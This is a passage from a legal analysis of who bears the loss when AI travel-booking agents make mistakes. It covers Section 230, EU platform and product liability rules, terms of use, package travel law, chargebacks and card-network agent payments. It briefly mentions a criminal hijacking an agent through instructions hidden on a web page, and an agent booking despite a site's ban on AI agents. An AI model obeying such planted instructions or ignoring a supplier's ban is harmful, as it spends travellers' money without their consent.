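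Plaintiffs may also claim that the AI agent itself is the defective product. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects them to allege that agents are defectively designed or lack safeguards, and Florida's attorney general has used that theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI. For a wrongly booked hotel, the economic loss rule is again an obstacle to such a claim.

*Platform Liability, Product Safety and Optimal Pricing* (Dawid, Kashefi and Muehlheusser, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether platforms *should* bear such losses. The platform in the model has no competitors. It sets the price and pays sellers a commission, as ride-hailing companies do, and the sellers decide how careful to be. If the platform lowers its price, more customers buy, and sellers respond to the higher demand by taking more care. Making the platform pay for part of the harm can lead it to lower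 its price, but if its share is too large, doing so is no longer worthwhile. Liability in the model benefits society only when it lowers the price, so the best rule is either no liability for the platform or the largest share that still has this effect.

The model covers services, so it is closer to travel than the battery cases are. But most front-end companies do not set the price of a room, so the mechanism that makes liability useful in the model is missing. There may still be reason to make them pay in some cases, because they control how carefully the agent chooses and checks a supplier, a factor the model leaves out.

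### Whether Section 230 covers what the AI writes

A US front-end company sued over what its agent said may invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". This is why a review site is not liable for a customer's false review of a hotel.

The immunity covers publishing, and courts have generally refused to extend it to selling. In *Oberdorf*, it blocked the claim that Amazon should have added safety warnings to the listing, because editing a listing is a publisher's work, but it did not block the claims about Amazon's part in the sale. Travel platforms have lost on the same distinction. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), a federal appeals court let the city ban rental platforms from processing bookings for unregistered homes, because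 the ban concerned transactions and did not require platforms to police listings. Massachusetts's highest court ruled similarly in 2021 against Turo, a website for renting private cars, in a dispute over rentals at Boston's airport.

An agent that enters June in a hotel's booking form and pays has carried out a transaction, so Section 230 is unlikely to help in failure A. It is less certain whether Section 230 covers what the agent tells the traveller, for example that the Madeira hotel is open all year when it is shut for the winter.

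The argument for immunity is that a language model rearranges other people's writing at a user's request. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* records the view that the developer did not create the specific reply and should keep its protection. On that view, a sentence about opening times taken from the hotel's listing is still the hotel's information. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a law firm's case for extending the immunity to generative AI, cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court held that a website did not lose its protection by using AI to moderate posts, which is very different from using AI to write them.

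The argument against immunity relies on Section 230's definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A model that composes a new sentence from several sources is at least partly responsible for it. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, as saying that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal.

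Two March 2026 rulings on fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks suggest that a platform's immunity may depend on whether it helped create the content. In *Bouck*, the court denied Meta immunity under Section 230 because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the advertisements. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the court upheld the immunity. The claims in *Bouck* later failed because federal securities law displaced them, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026).

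The case against Section 230 immunity is stronger, and some companies seem to recognise this. Character.AI, a chatbot company sued over harm to a user, did not use Section 230 as a defence (Fortune, 2025). Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as more reluctant to apply the section to generative AI, at least when a defendant asks for an early dismissal. No ruling has settled the question nationally.

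In a travel agent's chat, the company's immunity under Section 230 probably depends on what its software did. If the agent displays the hotel's own description word for word, the company is probably immune. If it ranks ten hotels and the traveller complains about the order, *Suddeth* favours the company. If it writes that the hotel is open all year, the company probably has no immunity, although the traveller must still prove a claim such as misrepresentation. A promise is riskier still. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a federal appeals court let a woman sue over Yahoo's promise to remove harmful content about her, even though Section 230 barred her complaint that it had left the content online. An agent that writes "we'll find you another room if this one falls through" could expose its company to a similar claim.

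### The EU test: what the consumer was led to believe

EU law starts with a similar protection. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 regulation on online services, a business that stores information for its users is not liable for it unless it knows that the content is illegal and fails to act promptly. Under Article 6(3), an online marketplace loses that protection against consumer protection claims if it presents an offer, or enables a purchase, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its authority or control, provides the service.

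The recitals give three examples: a platform that does not clearly display the trader's identity, one that withholds that identity or the trader's contact details until after the contract, and one that markets the service in its own name. An agent that names the hotel only in the confirmation email fits the second example, much like the garage in *Wathelet*. A careful designer would show the hotel's name beside the price and the payment button, in which case Article 6(3) probably does not apply.

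A company that loses the protection is liable for the closed hotel only if the traveller can point to a rule that it broke, such as the ban on misleading commercial practices, or to a national rule that treats it as the seller. Article 6(3) only prevents the company from arguing that it was merely storing someone else's information.

An AI agent's company may not qualify for that protection anyway. The protection covers information that users of the service provide, such as a hotel's listing, and a recommendation that the model writes does not obviously count. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice denied the protection's predecessor to a marketplace that plays an active role, for instance by optimising the presentation of sellers' offers or promoting them. Recommending one hotel out of hundreds is at least as active. The company could reply that a private chat publishes nothing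 to the public, so its service is not an "online platform" and Article 6(3) cannot apply. That argument would help it little, because Article 6(3) matters only to a company that otherwise qualifies for the protection.

### Predominant influence

The European Law Institute has proposed a rule that would create liability directly. Under Article 20 of its *Model Rules on Online Platforms* (2019), a platform is jointly liable with the supplier for breach of the supplier's contract if the customer can reasonably rely on the platform having a "predominant influence" over the supplier. Courts would consider, among other things, whether:

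- customers can make the contract only through the platform;
- the platform hides the supplier's identity or contact details until the contract is made;
- the platform can withhold customers' payments from the supplier;
- the platform largely determines the contract's terms, or sets the price;
- the marketing focuses on the platform and not on its suppliers; and
- the platform promises to monitor its suppliers' conduct.

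These criteria overlap heavily with the factors the American courts weighed, but the rule covers services and financial loss. In failure B, a platform with predominant influence would owe the couple the whole €2,000. The claim would not require a package, so a traveller who booked only a hotel would have the same one.

An online travel agency that takes the payment, writes the cancellation terms and advertises "our hand-picked hotels" would meet several criteria. Google's hotel booking would meet few, because the hotel or booking platform takes the money and handles the service. A personal agent would probably meet none that matter, since a traveller can book directly with any hotel that has its own website.

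The Institute's proposal has not become law. Three years later, EU lawmakers chose the narrower wording of Article 6(3), although a national legislature or court could still adopt the Institute's approach. The Court of Justice has used a comparable idea to decide which regulations a platform must follow. In 2017 it treated Uber as a transport business because it had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the drivers' service, including the maximum fare. In 2019 it declined to treat Airbnb as an estate agent, partly because hosts set their own rents. Neither case decided who compensates a customer, but they suggest that control of the price would be an important factor.

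The Consumer Rights Directive mainly gives travellers a right to information rather than money, until a legislature goes further. An online marketplace must tell consumers before they buy whether the other party is a trader and, where relevant, how the marketplace and that party share their obligations under the contract. The definition of an online marketplace covers software through which consumers contract with other traders, which fits an assistant that books hotels in its chat. A company that omits this information will struggle to blame the couple for thinking it was responsible.

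### Software as a defective product

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on the manufacturer's servers. The developer of an AI agent can therefore be liable as a manufacturer, whether or not it acted as a marketplace.

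The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Its recitals state that pure economic loss does not by itself create liability, so the couple's losses in failures A and B fall outside it.

An agent can still cause losses that product liability law covers. If it searches the couple's mailbox for their bookings and a defect makes it delete years of family photographs, they may be able to recover the cost of restoring them. A traveller with a severe nut allergy may also be able to claim for an injury if the agent was told of the allergy but ordered a meal containing nuts because a fault dropped the warning. The traveller would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts can order the company to disclose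 evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses.

The Directive also uses the Digital Services Act's test for marketplaces. An injured person can claim against a platform that leads consumers to believe that it, or someone under its control, supplies the product, if the platform does not name a responsible business in the EU within a month of being asked. An EU traveller hurt by a defective suitcase that an agent bought from an untraceable seller could therefore have a claim much like Oberdorf's. The Directive would not cover a traveller who had only lost a €1,400 hotel booking.

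## Whether terms of use can leave the risk with the traveller

A front-end company that would otherwise be liable can also cite, as a defence, the contract the traveller accepted when signing up. These contracts usually make the user responsible for what the AI produces and does. How much of that a court will enforce depends largely on where the traveller lives.

### What travellers agree to

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and its *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to everyone else. Both incorporate the company's *Service terms*, which date from 13 November 2026 and have a section on Dots. Among travel platforms, Expedia's *Terms of Service* for Canada have had a section on AI since at least January 2026, and Booking.com's *Customer terms of service* (2025) deal with AI assistants that other companies supply.

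| | OpenAI, Europe | OpenAI, elsewhere | Expedia, Canada | Booking.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Output "may not always be accurate", but OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care | The service comes "as is", and users rely on output at their "sole risk" | AI content comes "as-is", and Expedia accepts no responsibility for losses from relying on it | Booking.com promises reasonable care but does not guarantee suppliers' information |
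| Whose act a purchase is | The user's, who is "responsible for transactions made on your behalf" | The same | The account holder's, even if they "did not intend" the transaction | The customer's, who answers for anything that happens with the account |
| Duty to check | Set limits, review the agent's actions, monitor accounts and report errors to the bank or payment provider | The same | Supply correct information and accept the supplier's rules | Supply correct details and check the supplier's payment policy |
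| Limit on liability | No fixed sum for consumers | The larger of 12 months' fees and $100, and no indirect losses | Direct, foreseeable losses that Expedia's own actions caused | Reasonably foreseeable losses |
| Disputes | Local courts and local law | Individual arbitration or small claims court, under California law | Individual arbitration or small claims court, except in Quebec | Europeans can sue at home; others must sue in Amsterdam or England if their own law allows this |

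The same mistake can therefore cost OpenAI very different amounts. Its European terms leave it responsible for foreseeable losses, which would include the €1,600 the couple lose in failure A. Elsewhere, someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. The cap also applies to business users in Europe, such as a freelancer booking a work trip.

Expedia's AI clause covers the kind of loss Jake Moffatt suffered, since it disclaims responsibility for a customer's reliance on what the AI wrote. But the clause refers to "information and content", so a customer could argue that it doesn't cover an agent that enters the wrong date in a booking form.

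Both travel platforms also reserve a right to undo mistakes but do not give their customers the same right. Expedia can cancel a confirmed booking if the price was obviously too low, but its customers are responsible for transactions they did not intend. Booking.com has a similar rule on obvious errors and gives the example of a luxury suite offered for €1. Correcting such a price is reasonable because the customer should have noticed the error. By the same reasoning, a platform that books June should have noticed its mistake if the customer's request for May is in its own chat log.

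Booking.com forbids AI assistants to make bookings on its site without its written permission. If a traveller's personal agent does so anyway, the traveller breaches its terms. Booking.com can cancel the booking, possibly without a refund, and disclaims any costs resulting from the breach. A European court might well refuse to let it keep €1,400 because of the breach, since disproportionate penalties for consumers are suspect under EU law. The traveller would also have a good complaint against a front-end company whose agent ignored the ban.

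*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports similar clauses across the industry. It covers the terms that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat offered to EU consumers in November 2025. Two people reviewed each set using 59 questions. All six sets made users liable for output, and no provider accepted liability for it. The study also found that none described the service's functions clearly or gave any assurance of quality, but the finding on quality is too broad, because OpenAI promises Europeans reasonable skill and care. The study predates OpenAI's current section on Dots.

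### The companies' case

The companies have a fair argument for leaving some of the risk with the traveller. Only the user knows which week they want and can decide which accounts to connect. OpenAI begins its section on Dots by saying that users decide "what access, authority, and instructions" to give. A company that charges $20 a month cannot insure every purchase without raising its price or restricting what the agent may buy. If it had to refund every regretted booking, some travellers whose plans had changed would claim that the agent had misunderstood them.

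That argument works when the user types June by mistake, but it is much weaker when the user types May and the agent books June, because the company chose the model, wrote the standing instructions that go with each request and decided when the agent must stop and ask. Pandit and colleagues concede that holding users responsible for what they type could be considered fair, but they object to holding them responsible for output, which users cannot control.

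The companies' argument is strongest when they have carefully followed a clear instruction, but in that case they have not broken their duty of care, with or without these clauses. The clauses make a difference mainly when the agent was at fault.

### Declaring that there is no package

Package travel law leaves the least room for terms of use to shift risk to the traveller. Under Article 23 of the Package Travel Directive, organisers cannot declare themselves free of their duties, and travellers cannot waive their rights under the Directive. A contract term or a statement by the traveller that restricts those rights does not bind the traveller.

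Companies still declare that they are not organisers. Airbnb states in its European terms that it is not "an organiser or retailer of travel packages" under the Directive. Expedia has a similar clause in its August 2026 terms for bookings through partners' websites, apps and booking tools, which could include an AI assistant. This declaration may well be true, because if an assistant combines an Expedia room with a flight from somewhere else, the company behind the assistant is more likely to be the organiser. Whether a company is an organiser depends on what each company did, so Article 23 does not make Expedia one.

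The ban on waivers also applies to any box the couple tick while booking. A booking that meets the definition of a package is still a package even if they tick "I understand that this is not a package". The trader also cannot use its terms to make the traveller responsible for every error in an approved booking, because Article 21 makes the trader liable for booking errors unless the traveller actually caused them. The trader can still use the approval as evidence of who caused the error.

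A general clause in the terms of use cannot commit travellers to vouchers in place of refunds either. Under the European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, a traveller's acceptance of a voucher must be given on a durable medium, such as an email. Booking.com's standing warning that later purchases won't form a package would probably fail as an Article 5a notice, because it does not come with the invitation to make those purchases.

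### Unfair terms in Europe

When the trip is not a package, European consumers can turn to the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993. A term that the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract normally remains in force. The Directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly.

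OpenAI's clause making users responsible for what Dots do may mean only that the couple, rather than OpenAI, owe the hotel its €1,400, as they usually would under the ordinary rules on automated contracts. Or it may mean that they cannot recover their loss from OpenAI even if the agent was careless, which comes close to the example in the annex. When a term is ambiguous, the Directive requires courts to adopt the meaning most favourable to the consumer. A court would therefore probably choose the first meaning, and the couple could still sue OpenAI for lack of care.

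OpenAI could argue that its Service terms override its other terms, including the promise of reasonable skill and care, if the two conflict. That argument is weak against a consumer because the Directive requires plain and intelligible language, and few travellers would discover the override by comparing two documents.

Courts cannot review the fairness of a plainly worded definition of a contract's main subject. A company might also rely on this exception, arguing that its terms define the product as a fallible assistant that the user has agreed to supervise. But the exception should not protect a clause that decides who pays after an error, because that clause concerns the consequences of bad performance.

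A company that limits its liability too far risks losing the limit altogether. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that national courts cannot rewrite an unfair term to make it fair. A court that found a €100 cap unfair would have to ignore it rather than raise it to €1,000, and ordinary national law on damages would apply.

Another EU law, Directive 2019/770 on digital content and services, limits "as is" clauses. A digital service must have the qualities consumers can reasonably expect, taking its advertising into account. The company can offer less only if it specifically points out the missing quality and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. Ticking one box to accept all the terms is not enough. The remedies are a corrected service or a refund of some or all of its price, so the couple would need national law to recover the cost of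 a hotel.

In the UK, section 57 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a trader from excluding its duty of reasonable care and skill, or from limiting its liability to less than the consumer paid for the service. That minimum may be very small for an AI subscription. The Act's general fairness test, which resembles the EU one, is more useful to the couple. A company would find it hard to justify capping its liability at a few hundred pounds when it invites people to use its agent to spend thousands.

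### The American position

American courts are more willing to enforce such clauses. They usually uphold a cap on liability in a consumer contract unless a statute forbids it or the term is unconscionable, which broadly means unfairly imposed and grossly one-sided. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms outside Europe, does not let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, but that rule does not cover a careless mistake about a date.

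Arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the court, makes these clauses harder to challenge. The US Supreme Court upheld waivers of class actions in consumer arbitration in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), so users with small losses usually cannot combine their claims. OpenAI lets users opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Whether or not they opt out, they can take individual claims to a small claims court, but the $240 cap would still apply there.

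A claim about deceptive practices may work better, because it concerns what the company told customers rather than what it promised in the contract. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, stated that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", according to Morgan Lewis. The FTC was announcing several cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. It has since become less consistent about these cases, and in December 2025 it set aside its order against the writing tool Rytr, which was in the same group.

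Travellers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they have to use state law. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows claims over false statements about services and voids any waiver of its protection, so a liability cap in the terms might not limit a claim that the company misdescribed its agent. The traveller would still have to prove that the statement was false and that they relied on it.

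### What regulators expect

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, wrote in its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026), that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), this applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent. An online travel agency therefore cannot answer a complaint by blaming its AI developer.

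The CMA's guidance does not bind courts, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it confirms that the same consumer law applies to AI agents and human staff. That law is binding, and the CMA can now fine companies up to 10% of their annual global turnover for breaking it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) fits a travel company with its own assistant better than it fits the supplier of a personal agent. Its examples are agents that handle customer queries, process refunds, recommend products and manage marketing for a business. A personal agent works for the traveller, so its supplier could claim that the traveller is using it. The supplier would still have to describe its own service truthfully.

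The European Commission (2020) reported on an enforcement action by EU authorities over Expedia's terms, several of which limited or totally excluded the company's responsibility. The Commission took the position that EU consumer law does not allow a provider to limit or exclude responsibility for its own performance.

The EU is also planning a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for online services. The Commission consulted on it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. Pandit and colleagues submitted their early findings to that consultation and want lawmakers to restrict terms that make users liable for things they cannot control. Parliament and the member states must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so the Act will not help with trips people book now.

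### What an approval changes

Companies can protect themselves better with a clear confirmation screen than with a clause in their terms of use. For non-refundable bookings, Morgan Lewis suggests asking the traveller to confirm the destination, dates, number of travellers, total price and cancellation terms. Article 8 of the EU Consumer Rights Directive already requires websites to clearly show the main features and total price of the service immediately before the consumer orders. The order button must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous, or the consumer is not bound.

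The Court of Justice applied the rule to a hotel in *Fuhrmann-2* (C-249/21, 2022). A guest had reserved rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking" in German. When the guest did not turn up, the hotel sent a bill for the cancellation. The Court held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page, and left the German court to decide whether those words were enough.

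The rule assumes that a person reads the button. That is true in a chat with its own checkout, such as Google's AI Mode. But when one of OpenAI's Dots books on a hotel's website, the agent presses the button, and the traveller may see only a message that the booking is done. The hotel has done what the law requires and usually cannot tell that no person read the button. Any useful warning has to come from the front-end company.

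A traveller's approval settles what an unclear instruction meant and transfers to the traveller the risk of the details they could see. It does not make them responsible for facts missing from the screen, such as that the hotel is closed or that the journey is on two separate tickets. A traveller who approves a €2,400 total has not approved dates that appear only behind a link, or changes the agent makes a week later.

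A company's confirmation screen protects it less if it advertises the service as a way to stop worrying about the details on that screen. Morgan Lewis finds disclosures "less convincing" when a company markets a hands-free booking assistant and then requires travellers to confirm everything themselves. Travellers who have to check every line get much less than the advertisement offered. Under the Consumer Rights Act, what a trader tells a consumer about a service can become a contract term if the consumer took it into account when deciding to buy. EU countries must give consumers a remedy, including compensation, for harm from misleading advertising.

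OpenAI's wording is more moderate and calls for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". It is reasonable to expect a traveller to check a non-refundable €1,400 room, but the traveller can do so only if the agent stops before it pays. If the agent reports the booking only after buying it, a traveller who reviews it that evening will find the mistake too late.

### The wrong month, with and without dates on the screen

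Suppose again that the couple asked for a week in May and the agent chose a hotel for June. In one version it writes, "I've found a sea-view room for €1,400. Shall I book it?" and they say yes. They have approved a room and a price. A clause requiring them to review the agent's actions does not help the company, because the agent gave them no date to review.

In the other version, the assistant shows "7–14 June, non-refundable" directly above the payment button, and the couple press it. The agent still made the first mistake, but they could have caught it by reading one line. English courts can reduce damages for the claimant's own fault when the business has broken a duty of reasonable care. If a judge blamed both sides equally, the couple would recover €800 of their €1,600. A stricter judge might find that their approval was the real cause of the loss and award nothing. The company should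 bear the larger share if the same screen showed flights for 7–14 May, because its software could have caught the mismatch.

| What the couple can recover | No dates on the screen | June dates above the payment button |
|---|---|---|
| Package in the EU or UK | €1,600 | €1,600, or less if the court reduces the award for their oversight |
| Separate bookings in the EU or UK | €1,600, if they prove carelessness | Part of the €1,600, or nothing |
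| Separate bookings under OpenAI's terms outside Europe, with a $20 monthly subscription | At most $240, unless the cap fails | Probably nothing |

If a personal agent clicked the hotel's button, the front-end company cannot blame the couple for overlooking the June dates, because only the company's own software had the chance to read them.

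## Who bears the loss among the businesses

Terms of use bind only the front-end company and the traveller, so a business that has compensated a traveller can still try to recover the money from a supplier, the AI developer or a bank. Skift (2026), a travel trade outlet, wrote in March that the industry was spending billions on AI booking before anyone had answered who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Existing law and card rules answer much of that question, though few were written with AI agents in mind.

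### Redress under package travel law

Article 22 of the Package Travel Directive gives an organiser that has compensated a traveller a right of redress against "any third parties which contributed to the event". A retailer has the same right when the law makes it responsible for the package. In failure B, the organiser could clearly claim against the closed hotel. The wording is not limited to travel businesses, so it could also cover a developer whose model changed May to June. The organiser still has to prove what the third party contributed. Article 23 prevents travellers from waiving their rights but does not protect organisers, so a contract between businesses can probably limit redress unless national law forbids it.

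The European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive (EU) 2015/2302* (2026) adds a faster remedy. A supplier that cancels or fails to provide a service in a package must refund the organiser's payments for it within seven days. The period starts the day after the cancellation or on the day the service was due, whichever is earlier. During the pandemic, organisers owed travellers refunds while suppliers still held the money, and no EU rule set a deadline for suppliers to return it. The seven-day limit leaves an organiser time to refund travellers within its own 14-day deadline, or to pay for a replacement service if the trip goes ahead.

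The new rule covers only money that the organiser itself paid. If the couple's card paid the hotel directly, the organiser cannot recover anything under the rule, even though it may owe the couple a new room. The rule also covers no more than the price, so the organiser must pursue the extra €600 through ordinary redress. If the organiser bought the room from a wholesaler, the hotel may reply that the organiser never paid it.

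A right of redress is worth little if the other business can't pay or is hard to sue. If an organiser reimburses the couple €2,000 and then finds the hotel insolvent, it joins the other unsecured creditors. If they receive ten cents in the euro, it recovers €200. An Irish organiser can use the European Small Claims Procedure against a Portuguese hotel for claims of up to €5,000, but against a hotel outside the EU it may have only its contract and a foreign court. Large online agencies usually avoid these problems by deducting what a hotel owes from their next payment to it, but a new front-end company that sends a hotel two guests a year can't do that.

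### What the businesses' own contracts say

Businesses often agree in advance who will bear these losses through an indemnity, a promise by one to cover another's loss. Contracts between hotels and online agencies commonly require the hotel to rehouse a guest at its own expense if it has no room. Under such a clause, the hotel bears the whole €2,000 in failure B, as long as it can pay.

Contracts with AI developers tend to leave most of the loss with the business using the AI. Developers' standard business terms typically warn that output may be wrong, limit indemnities to matters such as copyright claims, and cap liability at about a year's fees. Suppose a front-end company pays a developer €50,000 a year, and a model update makes its agent misread dates in 200 bookings, at a cost of €1,600 each. The company owes €320,000 and can recover at most €50,000 from the developer. A software fault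 can repeat the same mistake until somebody notices, whereas a human travel agent's mistakes are scattered.

English courts can strike down unreasonable limits on liability in a business's standard terms, but the developer would have a decent argument that its limits are reasonable. It does not know whether a customer will use the model to book rooms or draft emails, and the front-end company decided to let the output reach a payment page unchecked. The front-end company can therefore pass on the loss from a hotel's failure more easily than the loss from its own agent's mistake.

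Airlines have enough bargaining power to choose who carries the risk. In 2009 United Airlines stopped some travel agencies from using its merchant account, according to TravelAge West's *United Announces New Policy* (2009). Those agencies had to charge customers' cards in their own names, pay the card costs and settle with the airline in cash. United threatened to bill them $75 for each ticket sold through the wrong account. American Airlines' *Addendum to Governing Travel Agency Agreements (GTAA)* covers agencies that the airline has restricted and that then try to book through third parties or partners. A front-end company that buys tickets through an agency can therefore cause trouble for both itself and the agency.

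The company behind a personal agent usually has no contract with the hotel or airline, so neither has promised to indemnify the other. A business that wants to recover its money from the other must show negligence or some other legal wrong.

### How a chargeback works

Travellers who paid by card can often avoid this chain by asking the card issuer for a chargeback. The procedure comes from the card networks' rules, so it usually covers debit cards too. In failure B it runs as follows:

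1. The couple tell their issuer that the hotel was closed and send the booking confirmation. Visa generally allows 120 days from the date the service was due.
2. The issuer matches the complaint to one of the network's dispute reasons, here a service that the merchant did not provide, and files it.
3. The network moves €1,400 back from the acquirer, the bank that handles the merchant's card payments. The acquirer takes it from the merchant, often with a fee.
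4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence, usually within about a month.
5. If the banks still disagree, the network decides and charges the loser.

The merchant of record pays because its contract with the acquirer makes it responsible for payments taken in its name. An online agency that is legally only an intermediary can therefore still lose the €1,400. If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer normally bears the loss, which is why acquirers often hold back part of a travel company's takings. So in failure D, couples who paid by card may get their €2,400 back even if nobody arranged insolvency cover.

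A chargeback can't exceed the payment, so it doesn't cover the extra €600. It also doesn't decide anyone's legal rights. A merchant that believes it delivered what it sold can still sue the customer, although few would do so over one hotel room.

Failure A is much harder for the couple. The hotel will probably win the dispute because it can show a June reservation, a non-refundable rate and a room ready on those dates. If the front-end company took the payment, the couple can argue that it did not supply what they ordered. The company must then produce a record of the order, and its chat log includes the couple's request for May.

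### Payments the traveller authorised

Payment law protects people much better against unauthorised payments than against bad purchases. This difference matters for AI agents because the traveller has usually given the agent a card and permission to use it.

In the United States, federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama appeals court applied that definition to a man who had lent his card to a business associate and, he said, told him to spend no more than $500. The associate spent about $5,300. The court held that the $50 limit did not apply because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily.

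The official commentary on the federal debit card rules takes the same approach. A customer who lets someone use their card is liable when that person exceeds the permission given, until the customer tells the bank to stop. A traveller who lets one of OpenAI's Dots spend up to $1,500 and finds a charge for $2,000 is in a similar position. The traveller could object that software is not a person and cannot hold authority, but that may weaken their case, since a payment made with the traveller's own tool looks like the traveller's own payment.

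The claim is stronger if a criminal takes control of the agent, for example through instructions hidden on a web page. The criminal never had permission, so the bank would have to argue that connecting the card to the agent amounted to permission for whatever followed.

In the EU and the UK, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, or £35 in the UK, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove consent, fraud or gross negligence, and a record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough. EU lawmakers agreed on replacement rules in November 2025, but those do not apply yet.

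Online card payments in Europe usually need a second check, such as approval in the bank's app, tied to the amount and the payee. If the couple approve €1,400 to the Hotel Mar, they have authorised the payment, even though their agent chose the wrong month and the bank never saw the dates. They have a much better case for a refund if an agent pays without any approval from them, or after they told it only to search.

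A narrower EU and UK rule covers some payments that the customer did authorise. If the customer agreed to a charge without knowing its exact amount, and the merchant took more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer can reclaim it from the bank within eight weeks. This could help when an agent leaves card details with the hire firm for a €300 car and the firm later charges €900. It doesn't help when the agent books a room at the agreed price for the wrong month.

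American credit card holders can also dispute a charge for services not delivered as agreed, but federal law requires them to do so in writing within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. If a couple pay in January for a week in May, that deadline will pass before they arrive, so they have to rely on the card network's longer one. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) described the legal protections for purchases by AI agents as "murky" in October. But the law is fairly clear when an agent with permission to pay makes a wrong choice, and it mostly favours the bank.

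### Section 75 and the missing link

British credit card holders have a stronger right. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card issuer is jointly liable with the supplier for a breach of contract or a misrepresentation. Each item must itself cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, so an £80 tour does not qualify even if it is bought with a £1,200 hotel stay. The customer need only have paid part of the price by credit card. The section does not cover debit cards. In 2007 the House of Lords confirmed in *Office of Fair Trading v Lloyds TSB* that it covers purchases abroad.

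Section 75 covers the customer's whole claim. The couple whose hotel was closed can therefore ask the issuer for the €1,400 and also for the €600, which a chargeback cannot give them. The issuer can then claim an indemnity from the hotel.

Section 75 applies only if the cardholder has a contract with the supplier that broke its promise and the issuer lent the money under arrangements with that same supplier. If the couple pay the hotel directly, both conditions hold. If they pay an online agency that only arranged the booking, the issuer will say that section 75 does not apply, because the agency took the money but the hotel broke the contract.

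Courts have reached different results on whether section 75 covers a card payment made through a third party. In *Bank of Scotland v Alfred Truman* (2005), the High Court applied it where a firm of solicitors had taken card payments for a car dealer through its own merchant account. In *Steiner v National Westminster Bank* (2022), it rejected a claim over a timeshare where the payment had gone to a trustee company. An agency that collects money on the hotel's behalf looks more like the solicitors. If the agency sells the room in its own name without ever disclosing the hotel, or is the organiser of a package, the question does not arise because the agency is the supplier.

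A personal agent that pays through the traveller's account on the hotel's own website keeps the chain intact. A general assistant might break it without the traveller noticing, for example by paying a booking platform one week and the hotel the next. EU law has a similar rule for loans taken out to buy a particular thing, but an ordinary credit card rarely meets its conditions.

### What the card networks have added for agents

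In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a system for payments by AI agents. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay replace the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to a particular agent. The cardholder can set limits on what the agent may buy, and the network can check the purchase against them. In September, Google announced its own payments protocol, in which the user signs a mandate. In October, Visa announced a protocol that lets sellers tell approved agents from other automated visitors.

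These 2025 systems mainly improved the evidence in disputes. Visa's announcement described the data that agents send it as a way to help manage disputes. The existing procedure stayed in place, and neither network promised refunds for an agent's bad choices. The networks revise their rules regularly, so anyone deciding a claim should use the version in force on the day of the payment.

Better records still change some results. If the couple's mandate reads "hotel in Funchal, 7–14 May, up to €1,500", a June booking falls outside it, and they can show the mandate to the issuer. The front-end company can hardly deny the mistake. If the mandate reads only "hotel, up to €1,500", the June booking fits it, and the hotel can point out that the agent, amount and payee all matched. A front-end company that records only a spending limit therefore helps the hotel and the bank more than its own customer.

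### United's ban

Some suppliers do not want to deal with AI agents at all. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines added a ban to its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new wording, which prohibits using AI agents to "make, modify or service a Ticket", or to buy any other product from the airline.

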